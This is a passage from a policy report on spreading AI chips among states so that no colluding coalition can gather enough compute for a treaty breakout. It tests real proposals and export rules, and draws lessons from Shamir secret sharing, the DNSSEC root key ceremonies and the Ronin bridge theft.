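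Linear programmes tend to produce answers like this because they use all the room the list allows. The equal division of 100,000 each gives up one-sixth of the line's ceiling but keeps every possible pair below B, including pairs that nobody suspected. A designer who does not fully trust the list can add an upper limit for each host to the programme. In the line, a limit of just under 100,000 chips would restore the equal division.

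### Why a list is better than a number

Negotiators might prefer a single rule, such as "no three hosts may hold B", because nobody would have to judge which governments are friends. Game theorists have studied the limits of such rules. In a simple game, every coalition either wins or loses, and adding members to a winning coalition never makes it lose. A weighted voting game is a simple game in which each player has a weight and a coalition wins if its total weight reaches a cutoff. Each host's chip count works like a weight, and B works like the cutoff.

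*Simple Games versus Weighted Voting Games* (Hof, Kern and colleagues, 2018) uses a ring to show that some simple games can't be represented by giving each player a weight and setting one cutoff for winning. Suppose six hosts in a ring hold 100,000 chips each, and only neighbours cooperate. Any neighbouring pair can break out with 200,000 chips. Hosts 1, 3 and 5 hold 300,000 but can't break out, because none of them would work with the others. No set of weights with one cutoff reproduces this, because three separate pairs cover the ring, so the total weight must be at least three times the cutoff. One of the two alternating trios must then have at least one and a half times the cutoff, which would wrongly count it as able to break out.

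If a rule assigns each host a weight, a harmless group might weigh more than a dangerous one, even with the best choice of weights. The ratio between them is then provably never more than n/4, where n is the number of hosts, so with 12 hosts a harmless group might weigh up to three times as much as a dangerous one. A rule based only on total weight would therefore either forbid harmless arrangements, wasting part of the pool, or miss dangerous ones.

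Computer scientists reached a similar conclusion about networks that must keep working when some machines fail or send false information. Under the older rule, which counts machines, many protocols need more than 3f machines to survive f faulty ones, so a network of 12 can tolerate three. The newer approach lists the groups of machines that might fail together. *Asymmetric Distributed Trust* (2019) calls this list a fail-prone system and traces the idea to several authors working separately. A network can use the list if no three groups on it together include every machine. *Symmetry all the way down* (2026) still uses this condition.

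If the 12 hosts jointly kept the register of chips, each running one copy, they could apply this condition. Under the counting rule, 12 copies cannot survive five liars, so the bloc of five would rule out the arrangement. The arrangement meets the list-based condition, however, because even the three largest blocs include only ten of the 12 hosts. The register would survive lies by any one bloc, but not by any two blocs at once, because three pairs of blocs are enough to include every host.

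The same list of feasible coalitions can allow a safe pool but not a safe joint register. In the ring of five, a pool of almost 2.5B would be safe, but a joint register would fail the condition because three neighbouring pairs include every host.

### How fast the margin disappears

Better algorithms lower B every year, and a placement that only just satisfies the limits soon stops satisfying them. If B falls by a factor g each year, a coalition with S chips reaches it after

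months = 12 × log(B/S) ÷ log(g)

In the example, B starts at 200,000 and each bloc holds 120,000. At the threefold yearly rate that Scher and colleagues use, one bloc's chips are enough after about 5.6 months, and at a sixfold rate after about 3.4 months. The effective threshold is then one again.

The designer can leave headroom by starting with a smaller pool. A placement that must last T years has to satisfy the limits with B/g^T in place of B. The table applies this to five blocs with equal shares and covers only the case where one bloc acts alone.

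| Yearly fall in B | Time until one bloc's 120,000 chips are enough | Largest pool that stays safe for one year | Largest pool that stays safe for two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 8.8 months | 500,000 | 250,000 |
| 3-fold | 5.6 months | 333,000 | 111,000 |
| 6-fold | 3.4 months | 167,000 | 28,000 |
| 10-fold | 2.7 months | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 60-fold | 1.5 months | 17,000 | 280 |

Guarding against any two blocs would require halving the pools in the last two columns. The rows differ by far more than a better division of chips could gain. Giving blocs rather than hosts equal shares roughly doubled the ceiling, from 480,000 to 1,000,000. Algorithmic progress at the threefold rate cancels that gain in eight months.

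A ban on algorithm research would help more than any change in placement. If it slowed the yearly fall in B from threefold to 1.5-fold, one bloc's 120,000 chips would stay below B for about 15 months instead of 5.6. But the designer must assume a rate before knowing how well the ban works. If that rate is too low, a coalition could break out even while every limit in the register is met.

Faster enforcement also creates headroom. Halving the response time doubles B, which makes up for about 7.6 months of progress at the threefold rate and 4.6 months at the sixfold rate. Unlike shrinking the pool, this does not reduce the computing available for permitted work, but it works only once.

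### Rebalancing the pool

Because the margin keeps shrinking, the agreement would have to review each host's limit regularly. For urgent changes, the MIRI draft already lets the head of the Technical Body immediately lower the FLOP thresholds or the permitted size of unmonitored clusters. The change lasts 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. The council begins with only the United States and China as members, and either can veto. A similar power could lower host limits quickly enough, since B falls by only about 9 per cent in 30 days at the threefold rate. But crews would still have to remove the chips above the new limit.

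The easiest way to reduce a host's share is not to replace its worn-out chips. If chips last four years and wear out evenly, each bloc would lose a quarter of its stock in the first year, falling from 120,000 to 90,000. At the threefold rate, B would fall to 67,000 over the same year. Waiting for chips to wear out therefore keeps pace only if B falls by no more than about 1.33-fold in that year, which is slower than every published estimate in the table. At faster rates, the agreement would have to require working chips to be switched off or removed.

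Replacing old chips can also increase a host's share by accident. If the bloc of five replaced its 120,000 H100s one for one with GB200s, each equal to 2.5 H100s, it would hold 300,000 H100-equivalents and could break out alone. The limits must therefore apply to computing capacity, and a host that installs faster chips must accept fewer of them.

When the ceiling drops below the size of the pool, rearranging chips isn't enough and the pool has to shrink. Scher and colleagues consider the extreme case of decommissioning the world's AI chips and the factories that make them, and estimate that a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild the infrastructure for a breakout. They chose to let chips remain to preserve safe uses of existing AI, and are optimistic that strong verification and the political will to enforce the rules would be enough. As a precedent for states giving up equipment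 they already own, they cite the 1922 Washington naval treaty, which obliged the United States and other powers to scrap dozens of large warships.

Alliances can change faster than algorithms improve. If one of the lone hosts joined the bloc of two, the enlarged bloc would hold 240,000 chips and could break out immediately. Dividing the 600,000 chips equally among the four blocs, at 150,000 each, would still be safe, but the enlarged bloc would first have to give up 90,000 chips, and the other three would need about 90 megawatts of spare power and cooling to run them. If the agreement instead stopped replacing the bloc's chips, its stock would take eight months to fall below 200,000. By then B would be under 100,000 at the threefold rate, so the bloc could still break out.

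The enlarged bloc would also have little reason to cooperate. Inspectors would be asking a government to hand over chips because of its new alliance, just when it and its partners first held enough to refuse. A designer could avoid this by guarding against any two blocs from the start, since a merger of two blocs is permanent collusion between them. In the example, the pool would have to shrink by about a sixth, from 600,000 chips to just under 500,000, with almost 100,000 in each bloc. This would also protect against a mistake in the list, such as treating two secretly allied governments as independent. However, the protection against two blocs would start with almost no margin for algorithms that need fewer chips.

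More spare capacity would make rebalancing easier. If every bloc had powered and cooled halls standing partly empty, the parties to the agreement could send new chips to any bloc and move old ones without waiting for construction. But spare halls would also shorten a breakout, because a coalition gathering its chips in one place would already have room for them.

Control over new chips also matters, because a bloc that can make its own could rebuild its share of the pool after the agreement had cut it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests spreading the chip supply chain so that no single state or bloc can produce chips alone, and notes that even now no state has a complete domestic supply chain for the most advanced chips. Spreading the supply chain would require the same list of blocs as placing the chips, and factories take much longer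 to move than servers.

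## Would existing proposals and rules withstand collusion?

A distribution of chips passes the placement test if every feasible coalition falls short of the breakout quantity, B, which is 200,000 H100-equivalents in the 12-host example. This section tests four real cases: the current locations of data centres, a plan for an international AI project, an American export rule, and a proposal for middle powers to build AI together. None was designed to stop host states from colluding, so one that fails the test may still serve its own purpose. The comparisons with B are this report's own calculations.

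### Chips left where companies put them

Companies chose the sites of today's data centres, and they care most about getting electricity quickly. In a financial model of these choices by Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, with Teddy Tawil, speed matters far more than cheap power or tax breaks. A one-year delay costs a typical 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life, so a company should be willing to pay double the American price of electricity to open a year earlier. The United States and the UAE lead their ranking of countries, and Germany comes last.

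A treaty that spread chips over many countries would work against this incentive. The 600,000 chips in the 12-host example need about 600 megawatts. If the cost of delay grows in proportion, waiting one extra year for sites in slower countries would cost about $3 billion.

When companies choose where to build, AI compute is heavily concentrated. By the Carnegie estimate, almost three-quarters of the world's advanced clusters were in the United States in May 2025, and newer data show no sign that they are becoming more dispersed. Xie, Bistline and colleagues (2026), in *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization*, used public records to identify AI data centres and measured them by power capacity. The United States had 67 per cent of the total in 2024. If companies carry out their published plans, its share will rise to 73 per cent by 2030, and the ten largest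 national markets will hold 93 per cent.

At 10 megawatts per 10,000 H100-equivalents, B needs about 200 megawatts. The United States had 9.2 gigawatts in 2024, 46 times what B needs, and Texas alone had more than nine times what B needs. The American government could reach B by seizing a single site. Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The coalition threshold is therefore currently one state.

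China could also break out alone. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's supply at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, 14 times B. One analyst counted the chips China had bought, smuggled, made or rented, and another worked backwards from what its AI models need. They compared results only at the end, and their totals were almost the same. They are confident in the estimate only to within a factor of ten, but even a tenth of it, 280,000, is more than B. Some of these chips are abroad, where Beijing could not seize them.

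Published figures for China vary widely because they count different things. Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of 1.12 million comes from Epoch AI data that exclude smuggled chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Xie and colleagues expect China to have 2.5 gigawatts of AI capacity in 2030, but 2.8 million H100-equivalents would already draw about 2.8 gigawatts. Public records therefore probably miss many Chinese sites, and an agreement would need China's own declarations to find them.

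A map of sites also understates American influence. Five American companies owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. These companies often build abroad, so ownership is a poor guide to location, but it gives Washington a way to put pressure on sites in other countries. A designer needs data on both ownership and location. Epoch AI now keeps a database that estimates where chips are from customs and domestic production figures.

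If the chips stay where they are, collusion between hosts hardly matters, because the United States and China could each break out without a partner. A treaty between them would therefore have to rely on inspection and the threat of retaliation. Placement rules could limit only other states, and even there the margin may be small. Europe's major publicly reported sites together have less computing power than New Carlisle, but New Carlisle has three and a half times B.

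### Half the chips in one country

Forethought proposes that several governments build AGI together, so that no single country controls superintelligence. It calls the plan "Intelsat for AGI", after the international satellite organisation, and defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful human work more cheaply than people can. It describes the plan as unfinished and expects many of the details to be wrong.

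The project would have nine founding members. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence, while the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany are important to the chip supply chain. Members would ban frontier training outside the project, which would hire one or more companies to develop the AI. Half the project's chips would be in the United States and half in other founding states.

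Forethought would guard against an American takeover by giving every founder's leaders access to kill switches. It would also encrypt the model weights and give each founder a part. Two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the weights.

A government would therefore need five partners to get the finished model but might need none to get the chips. The United States hosts half the pool's chips, so it alone would host B chips once the pool reaches 400,000.

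The project would probably be larger than that, because Forethought wants it to fund training runs three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. If the largest models of 2026 took 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is an unofficial guess, a run three times as large would need about 500,000 H100s for 90 days, and a run ten times as large would need about 1.7 million. The American half would then be about 250,000 or 840,000 chips.

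Encryption would keep the United States from getting the project's best model by seizing these chips, but it could use them to train another. Forethought names Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as possible contractors, and all three are American-owned. Their engineers would know how the project had trained its model, so they could start a new run with a method that had already worked.

The project's voting rules would not protect against an American seizure either. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes, enough to decide ordinary matters alone. Forethought classes enforcement of the agreement as a major decision, which requires two-thirds of the votes, so the United States could block a formal vote to punish it for a seizure.

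The kill switches are more useful because a founder could presumably use one without a vote. But the switch has to work in a building that the host's forces control, and MIRI estimates that mechanisms able to withstand a capable state are years away. Forethought concedes in a footnote that the United States might refuse to accept such switches.

The footnote suggests a milder alternative, in which each founder owns a fixed fraction of the GPUs and can destroy its own if it thinks others are breaking the agreement. How much protection this would give depends on where each founder's chips are located, which Forethought does not specify. If the United States owned every chip on its soil, the other founders could not destroy any of the chips it seized there.

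Mixing ownership within each site would work better. Suppose the founders and other investors owned the chips at every site in proportion to their shares in the project, so that the United States owned 52 per cent of the chips on its territory. If the other owners destroyed theirs during a seizure, the United States would keep 26 per cent of the whole pool. That would fall short of B as long as the pool stayed below about 769,000 chips, compared with 400,000 without mixed ownership. A run three times the size of today's largest would fit under this ceiling, but one ten times the size would not. These figures assume that every owner acts and that the destruction works.

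The other eight founders could also break out if they acted together. If the pool were 1,000,000 chips and the eight divided their half equally, each would hold 62,500, and any four would have 250,000. Forethought recommends that a small group of democracies form a coalition before negotiating with the United States, to give them more bargaining power. If all eight joined, the coalition would hold 500,000 chips, the same as the United States. It would be a useful counterweight to an American seizure, but it would also be another coalition that could feasibly break out.

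The nine founders are the United States and eight of its partners, so it is debatable how many independent blocs they form. If a designer counts them as one bloc, the pool must stay below B (200,000 chips). If the United States and the other eight are two independent blocs, the ceiling is 400,000. The Turkish vote of 2003 supports the second view, because it shows that a partner can refuse an American request even when a lot of money is at stake. But a refusal would protect only the chips outside the United States, and the United States would not need those.

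The plan would also leave China's 2.8 million H100-equivalents under Chinese control. Forethought encourages China to join as a non-founding member, but only founding members would host the project's chips. As a member, China would need the project's approval for training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP, a threshold its existing chips could reach in about four days if all were used for one run.

### A limit for each company

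The rule closest to a cap on how much AI compute one country may host was the Biden administration's AI diffusion rule, an export control written to govern which countries could buy advanced American chips and how many. It was meant to promote American products abroad while keeping control of the technology and gaining leverage in deals with other governments. The Trump administration had rescinded it by mid-May 2025.

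Under the rule, a trusted American company could have placed up to 7 per cent of its computing base in any one of a broad group of countries, including the Gulf states. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy estimated that for the largest companies this would exceed 320,000 H100-equivalents by 2027. That is 1.6 times B, so one company's sites in one country would be enough for a breakout. A foreign company that met strict security standards could also have bought the equivalent of 320,000 H100s by 2027.

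The largest company may have passed that level early. Seven per cent comes to 320,000 when the company's whole base is about 4.6 million. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned roughly 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or about 4 million excluding chips not yet installed. Seven per cent of those figures is 350,000 or 280,000, both above B.

The larger problem is that the cap applied to each company separately, so several companies could have used their full allowance in the same country. A government that sent police to every site would then have got all the chips. Epoch AI puts Meta's holdings at 2.3 million chips, so Google and Meta together could have placed about 511,000 in one host state. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy thought that dividing chips among companies would lower the risk, and that a government would not find it easy to nationalise and merge their data centres.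 Better methods of linking distant sites have since weakened the second point.

A percentage cap also becomes looser as companies grow. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI chips roughly tripled in 2025. If a company's holdings tripled in a year, its allowance would rise from 320,000 to 960,000. At the threefold rate of algorithmic progress, B would fall to 67,000 over the same year, so the company's allowance would grow from 1.6 times B to more than 14 times B.

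With a few changes, the rule would be a workable placement limit. It would have to count every chip in the country, whoever owned it, set an absolute number that fell as algorithms improved, and apply to blocs as well as single countries. If a designer judged that three Gulf states might act together, their combined limit would be just under 200,000 chips, or about 67,000 each.

Some of the deals that followed exceeded the rule's allowance. Saudi Arabia's state-backed company Humain was to receive 18,000 of Nvidia's latest chips in the first phase, or about 45,000 H100-equivalents if each chip counts as 2.5. That is less than a quarter of B. But the administration was also reportedly considering a sale to the Emirati company G42 of more than a million H100-equivalents by 2027, or five times B. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy regarded tens of thousands of chips over two to three years as a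 manageable risk. They mainly wanted to keep frontier AI development in the United States, but that many chips would also pass the placement test.

### A lawful coalition

Governments might also pool chips for legitimate reasons. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), published by an Oxford research group, proposes joint development by "AI bridge powers", countries that have research talent, data and computing of their own but too little to keep up with the United States and China individually. The aim is to end their dependence on American or Chinese models, which the US or Chinese government could restrict or withdraw.

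The blueprint is useful evidence about collusion because it mainly claims that such a group could succeed. Abecassis and colleagues think that existing, planned and "within-reach" chips in Europe and other member countries would probably be enough to produce frontier models in the next few years, but that keeping up afterwards would probably take much more investment. They are arguing for the project, so they have a reason to be optimistic.

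Their own figures for 2025 suggest that the G7 countries other than the United States were still short of a month-long breakout. Together they had 79,000 H100-equivalents, against 231,000 in China and 1,079,000 in the United States, and would have needed about 73 days to match Grok 4's training run. The figures come from an Epoch AI list of known clusters and add up to about 1.4 million, less than a tenth of the chips that Epoch AI thinks were running worldwide at the end of that year, so the group's true total is probably higher.

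New European sites could give one or two host states enough compute to break out. The EU plans five "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. If each chip equals one H100, two host states would together reach B. If the chips are closer to GB200s, one site would hold about 250,000 H100-equivalents, and its host could break out alone. All the sites would be in EU member states, whose governments acted together to freeze Russia's reserves in 2022.

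Abecassis and colleagues also expect members to link some of their data centres across borders. The linked sites could train a model's first version together using distributed methods, and each could run and adjust finished models on its own. Abecassis and colleagues cite a Franco-British collaboration on federated learning, in which each site trains on its own data and shares only model updates. They still want a few core facilities, partly to bring researchers together and partly because chips perform slightly better when concentrated.

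Skilled people may be easier to find than Carnegie's warning about talent shortages suggests. Of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers on Google Scholar, Abecassis and colleagues count 87 who come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. This count is generous because it includes people born elsewhere who now work for American companies. A lawful project with good salaries could attract some of them home, but a group of governments that had just broken a treaty would find recruiting much harder.

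Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy are less hopeful about the same countries. They think that even the gigawatt-scale projects planned in France and Australia will at best match what industry leaders built years earlier. That is a serious objection to the blueprint, because its members need to catch up with a frontier that keeps advancing. But if an agreement stopped frontier training everywhere, a coalition that broke it would only need to match an old model. The coalition could then have enough chips for a breakout, even if it had too few for the blueprint's purpose.

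If the partnership existed when a treaty began, its members would already have joint staff, shared software and practice in training across borders, so a designer would have to count them as one bloc. The partnership also has an advantage, because a bloc that was really independent of both great powers would raise the ceiling on the pool. Abecassis and colleagues want to minimise the use of chips that foreign companies own or that stand outside member countries, which would make the group less dependent on Washington.

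### Spreading the world's whole stock

In all four cases, at least one state or close-knit group could still reach B. A more ambitious treaty could move the chips, but the size of the world's stock limits how much that could help.

The common figure for the stock is about 20 million, but sources disagree about whether it counts chips or computing capacity. Koopmanschap and Barten write of 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI, whose research they use, gives roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, so the unit is almost certainly computing capacity. The two measures differ widely for newer chips. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026, equal to 2 million H100s, or ten times B.

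Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were operational at the end of 2025 if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts global capacity at 17.1 million. These figures are close enough for the placement test, because B is much more uncertain than the stock.

Dividing 20 million by 200,000 gives 100 shares of exactly B, but each bloc must stay below B, so the world would need at least 101 separate blocs. The table applies the ceiling formula to each estimate. The last column uses the higher value of B, 500,000, which matches the unofficial guess for the largest models of 2026.

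| Stock in H100-equivalents | Blocs needed if any one may act | Blocs needed if any two may collude | Blocs needed if any one may act and B is 500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 million, running at the end of 2025 (low estimate) | 61 | 121 | 25 |
| 16 million, running at the end of 2025 (high estimate) | 81 | 161 | 33 |
| 17.1 million, Stanford HAI | 86 | 172 | 35 |
| 20 million, sold by the end of 2025 | 101 | 201 | 41 |

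The United Nations has 193 member states, but they form far fewer than 101 independent blocs, and many states have no large data centre. Xie and colleagues compare emissions from AI sites in 80 places, but they count American states separately, so their list covers fewer than 80 countries. Even the 25 blocs in the most favourable row would be hard to find among governments with different patrons, and each bloc would need power and cooling for several hundred thousand chips.

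The stock is also growing. Epoch AI reports that total 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, the 20 million of late 2025 would become 52 million by the end of 2026, and holding them safely would take 261 blocs. Satariano, Mozur and colleagues report a projection of about 200 million by the end of 2028 in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, which would take 1,001 blocs even if B did not fall. A treaty could halt the growth by stopping chip production, but it would still have to deal with the chips already made.

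Acting faster against a breakout would help more than finding a few extra blocs. If other governments could reliably stop a training run on seized chips within a week, matching Grok 4 in that time would take about 827,000 chips, and 25 blocs could hold all 20 million. With five blocs, the largest safe pool would rise from 1 million to about 4.1 million chips, only a fifth of the stock.

The five-bloc pool of under 1 million chips is smaller than what OpenAI alone was using at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI estimates at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. The five largest AI developers together probably used less than half of the world's total. Much of the rest is used to recommend posts and advertisements, run other companies' models or serve cloud customers. An agreement that relied on dispersal alone would require switching off about 95 per cent of the world's stock, including chips that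 do this ordinary work.

Finding those chips would also take time. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Epoch AI's survey of large data centres has identified facilities holding only 15 per cent of the world's frontier chips, although the survey was limited to large, visible sites. Until governments declare the rest, nobody can count the chips that a given group of hosts controls.

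## What do k-of-n key schemes teach about spreading compute?

Under Forethought's plan, any six of the nine founding governments could together decrypt the project's model, but five could not. Such rules come from cryptography, where a k-of-n scheme splits a key among n holders so that any k of them can use it but fewer cannot. A key is a secret number that decrypts data or signs a message so that others can check where it came from.

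A pool in which any four of 12 hosts could break out closely resembles a 4-of-12 key scheme. Treaty designers can therefore use much of the decades of experience with such schemes, including cases where holders colluded, lost their keys or turned out to depend on one another. The mathematics of these schemes is well established, but it carries over less well because chips behave differently from pieces of a key.

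### Shamir's scheme in small numbers

Adi Shamir's *How to Share a Secret* (1979) starts from a textbook puzzle. Eleven scientists want to lock their documents in a cabinet that any six of them can open and no five can. With ordinary padlocks they need 462 locks, and each scientist must carry 252 keys. Every group of five must lack the key to some lock, and no two groups can lack the same one, because together they include at least six people, who must be able to open the cabinet. There are 462 possible groups of five, so there must be 462 locks.

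Shamir's scheme uses a curve instead of padlocks. Two points determine a straight line, three determine a parabola, and in general k points determine a polynomial whose highest power of x is k − 1. A dealer chooses a curve whose value at x = 0 is the secret, then gives each holder a different point on it.

Suppose the secret is 5 and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. The dealer picks a slope at random, say 3, which gives the line 5 + 3x. All arithmetic is modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11.

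| Holder | Value of 5 + 3x | Share (remainder modulo 11) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 11 | 0 |
| 3 | 14 | 3 |

Holders 1 and 2 can now work out the line. It goes from 8 at x = 1 to 0 at x = 2, a change of −8, which equals 3 modulo 11, so the slope is 3. The value at x = 0 is therefore 8 − 3 = 5. Holders 2 and 3 also find a slope of 3, because their values go from 0 to 3. Going back two steps from x = 2 gives them 0 − 6 = −6, which is also 5 modulo 11.

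Holder 1 alone knows only that the line passes through 8 at x = 1. If the secret were 0, the slope would have to be 8, and if the secret were 1, the slope would have to be 7. Each of the 11 possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and the dealer was equally likely to pick any slope, so holder 1 has learned nothing about the secret. The dealer has to choose among all 11 slopes, because excluding 0 would let holder 1 rule out 8 as the secret. The arithmetic also has to use remainders, because with ordinary whole numbers and a positive slope, a share of 8 would show that the secret was less than 8.

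Real schemes use a much larger prime than 11, but the argument is the same for any k. Someone with k − 1 shares can fit exactly one curve to them for each possible secret.

Shamir suggested choosing n = 2k − 1. In a 3-of-5 scheme, the owner can lose any two shares and still recover the key, and a thief who then steals two of the remaining three learns nothing about the key. He thought threshold schemes ideal for "mutually suspicious individuals with conflicting interests", which describes the signatories of an AI treaty fairly well. He also warned against requiring everyone's consent, because any member's veto can paralyse the group.

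### Schemes for holders who are not equal

A plain k-of-n rule fits states badly because they differ in size and some of them act together. Cryptographers have developed several richer kinds of scheme, though not for chip treaties. The applications to the 12-host example are this report's own.

In Shamir's example of weighted shares, a company gives its president three points on the curve, each vice-president two and each other executive one, and any three points are enough to sign a cheque. The president can then sign alone, a vice-president needs one colleague, and ordinary executives must sign in threes. Similarly, a host state's chip count corresponds to its number of points, and the breakout quantity, B, to the threshold of three.

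If a dealer splits a key 4-of-12 among the example's hosts, the bloc of five can open the lock without anyone else. The dealer can easily prevent this by making one share for each bloc and giving every member a copy, so that the bloc of five counts only once. A 3-of-5 scheme among the blocs would then need three independent decisions. The chip plan that divided the pool by bloc had the same goal, but it had to cut each of those five hosts from 50,000 chips to 24,000 because chips, unlike key shares, can't be copied.

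In the late 1980s, the American cryptographer Gustavus Simmons proposed dividing key holders into compartments, so that opening a lock requires holders from several groups. For example, a dealer working modulo 11 could split the secret 5 into 9 and 7, because they add up to 16, which is 5 modulo 11. The dealer shares the 9 among the bloc of five hosts in a 3-of-5 scheme and the 7 among the other seven hosts in a 4-of-7 scheme. Even if all five bloc members cooperate, they can recover only the 9, which reveals nothing about the secret because the other number could be anything. The drawback is that any three bloc members can stop everyone from opening the lock by refusing to take part.

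An H100 does the same work in any bloc, so the hardware doesn't force a coalition to draw on more than one. The nearest equivalent to a key scheme's compartments is to keep every bloc's total compute below B.

In 1987 Mitsuru Ito, Akira Saito and Takao Nishizeki showed that a dealer can share a secret according to any list of authorised groups, as long as adding members never makes an authorised group unauthorised. As in the padlock example, the dealer makes one lock for each unauthorised group that would become authorised if anyone else joined, and gives its key to everyone outside that group. In digital form each lock is a piece of the secret, and a group needs every piece to recover it.

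In the earlier ring of six hosts, only neighbours would collude. A dealer who wants to stop every neighbouring pair from opening all the locks needs six padlocks, one for each pair, and withholds each padlock's key from its pair. Each host belongs to two pairs, so it holds the keys to the other four padlocks. Hosts 1 and 2 both lack the key to the padlock assigned to their pair, while hosts 1 and 4, on opposite sides of the ring, hold all six keys between them.

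As with the breakout groups in that ring, no set of weights with a single cutoff can express this rule. But the padlock method needs many padlocks when the list is long. A rule that any seven of 12 hosts can open a lock would need 924, one for each possible group of six. A list of feasible coalitions is usually short, so the method suits the problem.

In 1997, Martin Hirt and Ueli Maurer of ETH Zurich started from a list of the groups that an adversary might control, and asked when the participants could still carry out a joint calculation on private data. If the corrupt members only spy, the calculation can be perfectly secure when no two groups on the list together include everyone. If they may also lie, no three groups may together include everyone, which is the condition that the joint register of chips had to meet in the 12-host example. With five blocs, the register could not survive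 lies by any two at once, but spying by any two would be harmless because two pairs always leave out at least one bloc.

This list is the same as a list of feasible coalitions, and both assume that only one listed group acts at a time. If two listed groups join forces, the proof no longer applies. Cryptographers usually take the list as given, but in an AI treaty governments would have to write it. Real key schemes have often gone wrong at this step, in judging who depends on whom.

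### The internet's root key

The domain name system translates names, such as those of websites, into the numerical addresses that computers use. An extension called DNSSEC adds digital signatures so computers can check that answers are genuine. The chain of signatures leads back to a single root key, and whoever controlled that key could vouch for false entries.

IANA, the organisation that manages the internet's central registries, uses the key at ceremonies usually held four times a year. APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), written by a participant, explains that the key stays inside tamper-resistant devices that never connect to a network and can destroy it if they detect interference. The design adopted in 2010 has two sites, each with seven cryptographic officers drawn from the internet community, and at least three of a site's seven must take part in a ceremony. Another seven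 people hold shares of a recovery key for the encrypted backup, and five of them are needed to restore it. LACNIC, the address registry for Latin America and the Caribbean, published an officer's account of the April 2025 ceremony that names four officers, one more than the minimum.

IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists the 21 current holders under 17 country codes. At each site, the seven officers come from seven different countries. People directly affiliated with ICANN, PTI or Verisign, the organisations that run the root, may not serve. IANA can check this simple rule against blocs because employers are easier to identify than political loyalties.

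The spread of countries is less reassuring if allies count as one. Exactly three officers at each site come from NATO members, as many as the scheme needs: Sweden, the Czech Republic and the United States in the east, and Germany, Sweden and Iceland in the west. If governments held the officers' keys, a cautious designer would conclude that a single alliance could sign at either site. NATO countries also supply four of the seven recovery holders, one short of the five required.

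The officers are engineers and other specialists who volunteered, not governments, and a state would have to persuade or compel each of them. A bigger weakness for anyone who wants to copy the model is that both sites are in the United States. According to *Trusted Community Representative Roles*, each officer brings the key to a safety deposit box that holds the credentials for signing. An American government that seized a site could presumably force the boxes open without any officer's help. The devices might destroy the signing key if anyone tampered with them, but someone with the credentials wouldn't need to tamper with them.

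The foreign officers mainly serve as witnesses who watch the procedure and report to the public. The APNIC author says they are there for the sake of public trust. Like the officers, foreign inspectors at a chip site would make a violation by the host visible but could not physically prevent one.

### The Ronin bridge theft

Ronin is a blockchain that the company Sky Mavis built for its online game Axie Infinity. Players could move money between Ronin and the larger Ethereum network through a bridge guarded by nine computers called validators. Any withdrawal needed signatures from five of the nine, according to Ronin's *Community Alert*.

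On 23 March 2022 thieves took 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a digital token tied to the dollar, in two transactions. Ronin's post-mortem, *Back to Building* (2022), explains how the thieves collected five signatures. They tricked one Sky Mavis employee with a targeted message, then used that person's access to get into the company's systems and reach the four validators it ran.

The fifth signature came from the Axie DAO, a separate organisation connected with the same game. In November 2021 Sky Mavis had more users than it could handle and asked the DAO to help distribute free transactions. The DAO gave the company permission to sign certain transactions on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the permission. Three months later the thieves used it to get the DAO's signature.

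The formula for the effective threshold explains the failure. On paper, the bridge needed five validators, but Sky Mavis ran four, so two independent actors were enough. The forgotten permission reduced that number to one, so the honesty of the other four validators made no difference.

Nobody at the DAO chose to take part in the theft, which the FBI attributed to the Lazarus Group, hackers working for North Korea. A threshold sets how many keys are needed, whether the holders take part willingly or someone else controls their keys. In a chip pool, a company with remote access to sites in several countries could therefore give one party control of them all, even if every government is loyal to the agreement. Such access is common, since nearly half of data centre investment outside the United States is in sites operated by American companies. Temporary access carries the same risk, so a host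 that lets its neighbour's engineers run its data centre during a staff shortage should have to show afterwards that it has withdrawn their access.

The theft also went unnoticed for six days, until a user could not withdraw 5,000 ether. Sky Mavis had no system to watch for large outflows. Six days is about a fifth of the 29 days that four hosts would need to match Grok 4's training run. Inspectors would notice soldiers at a data centre within hours, but they might take longer to spot a remote takeover, since the chips would stay in place and keep running.

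Sky Mavis responded by increasing the validators from nine to 11, with a target of 21 within three months and eventually more than 100. That helps only if other organisations run the new ones, because the same attack would have compromised fifty validators on the company's own network. Its other main change may be more useful to a treaty designer. Sky Mavis said withdrawals of that size would in future need a human to act, which would protect the money even if someone again gained control of enough validators.

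### An election that nobody could count

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) made the opposite mistake. In 2025 it held an online election for seven posts using the Helios voting system. Three trustees each held part of the key for decrypting the result, and all three parts were required so that no two trustees could read the votes together.

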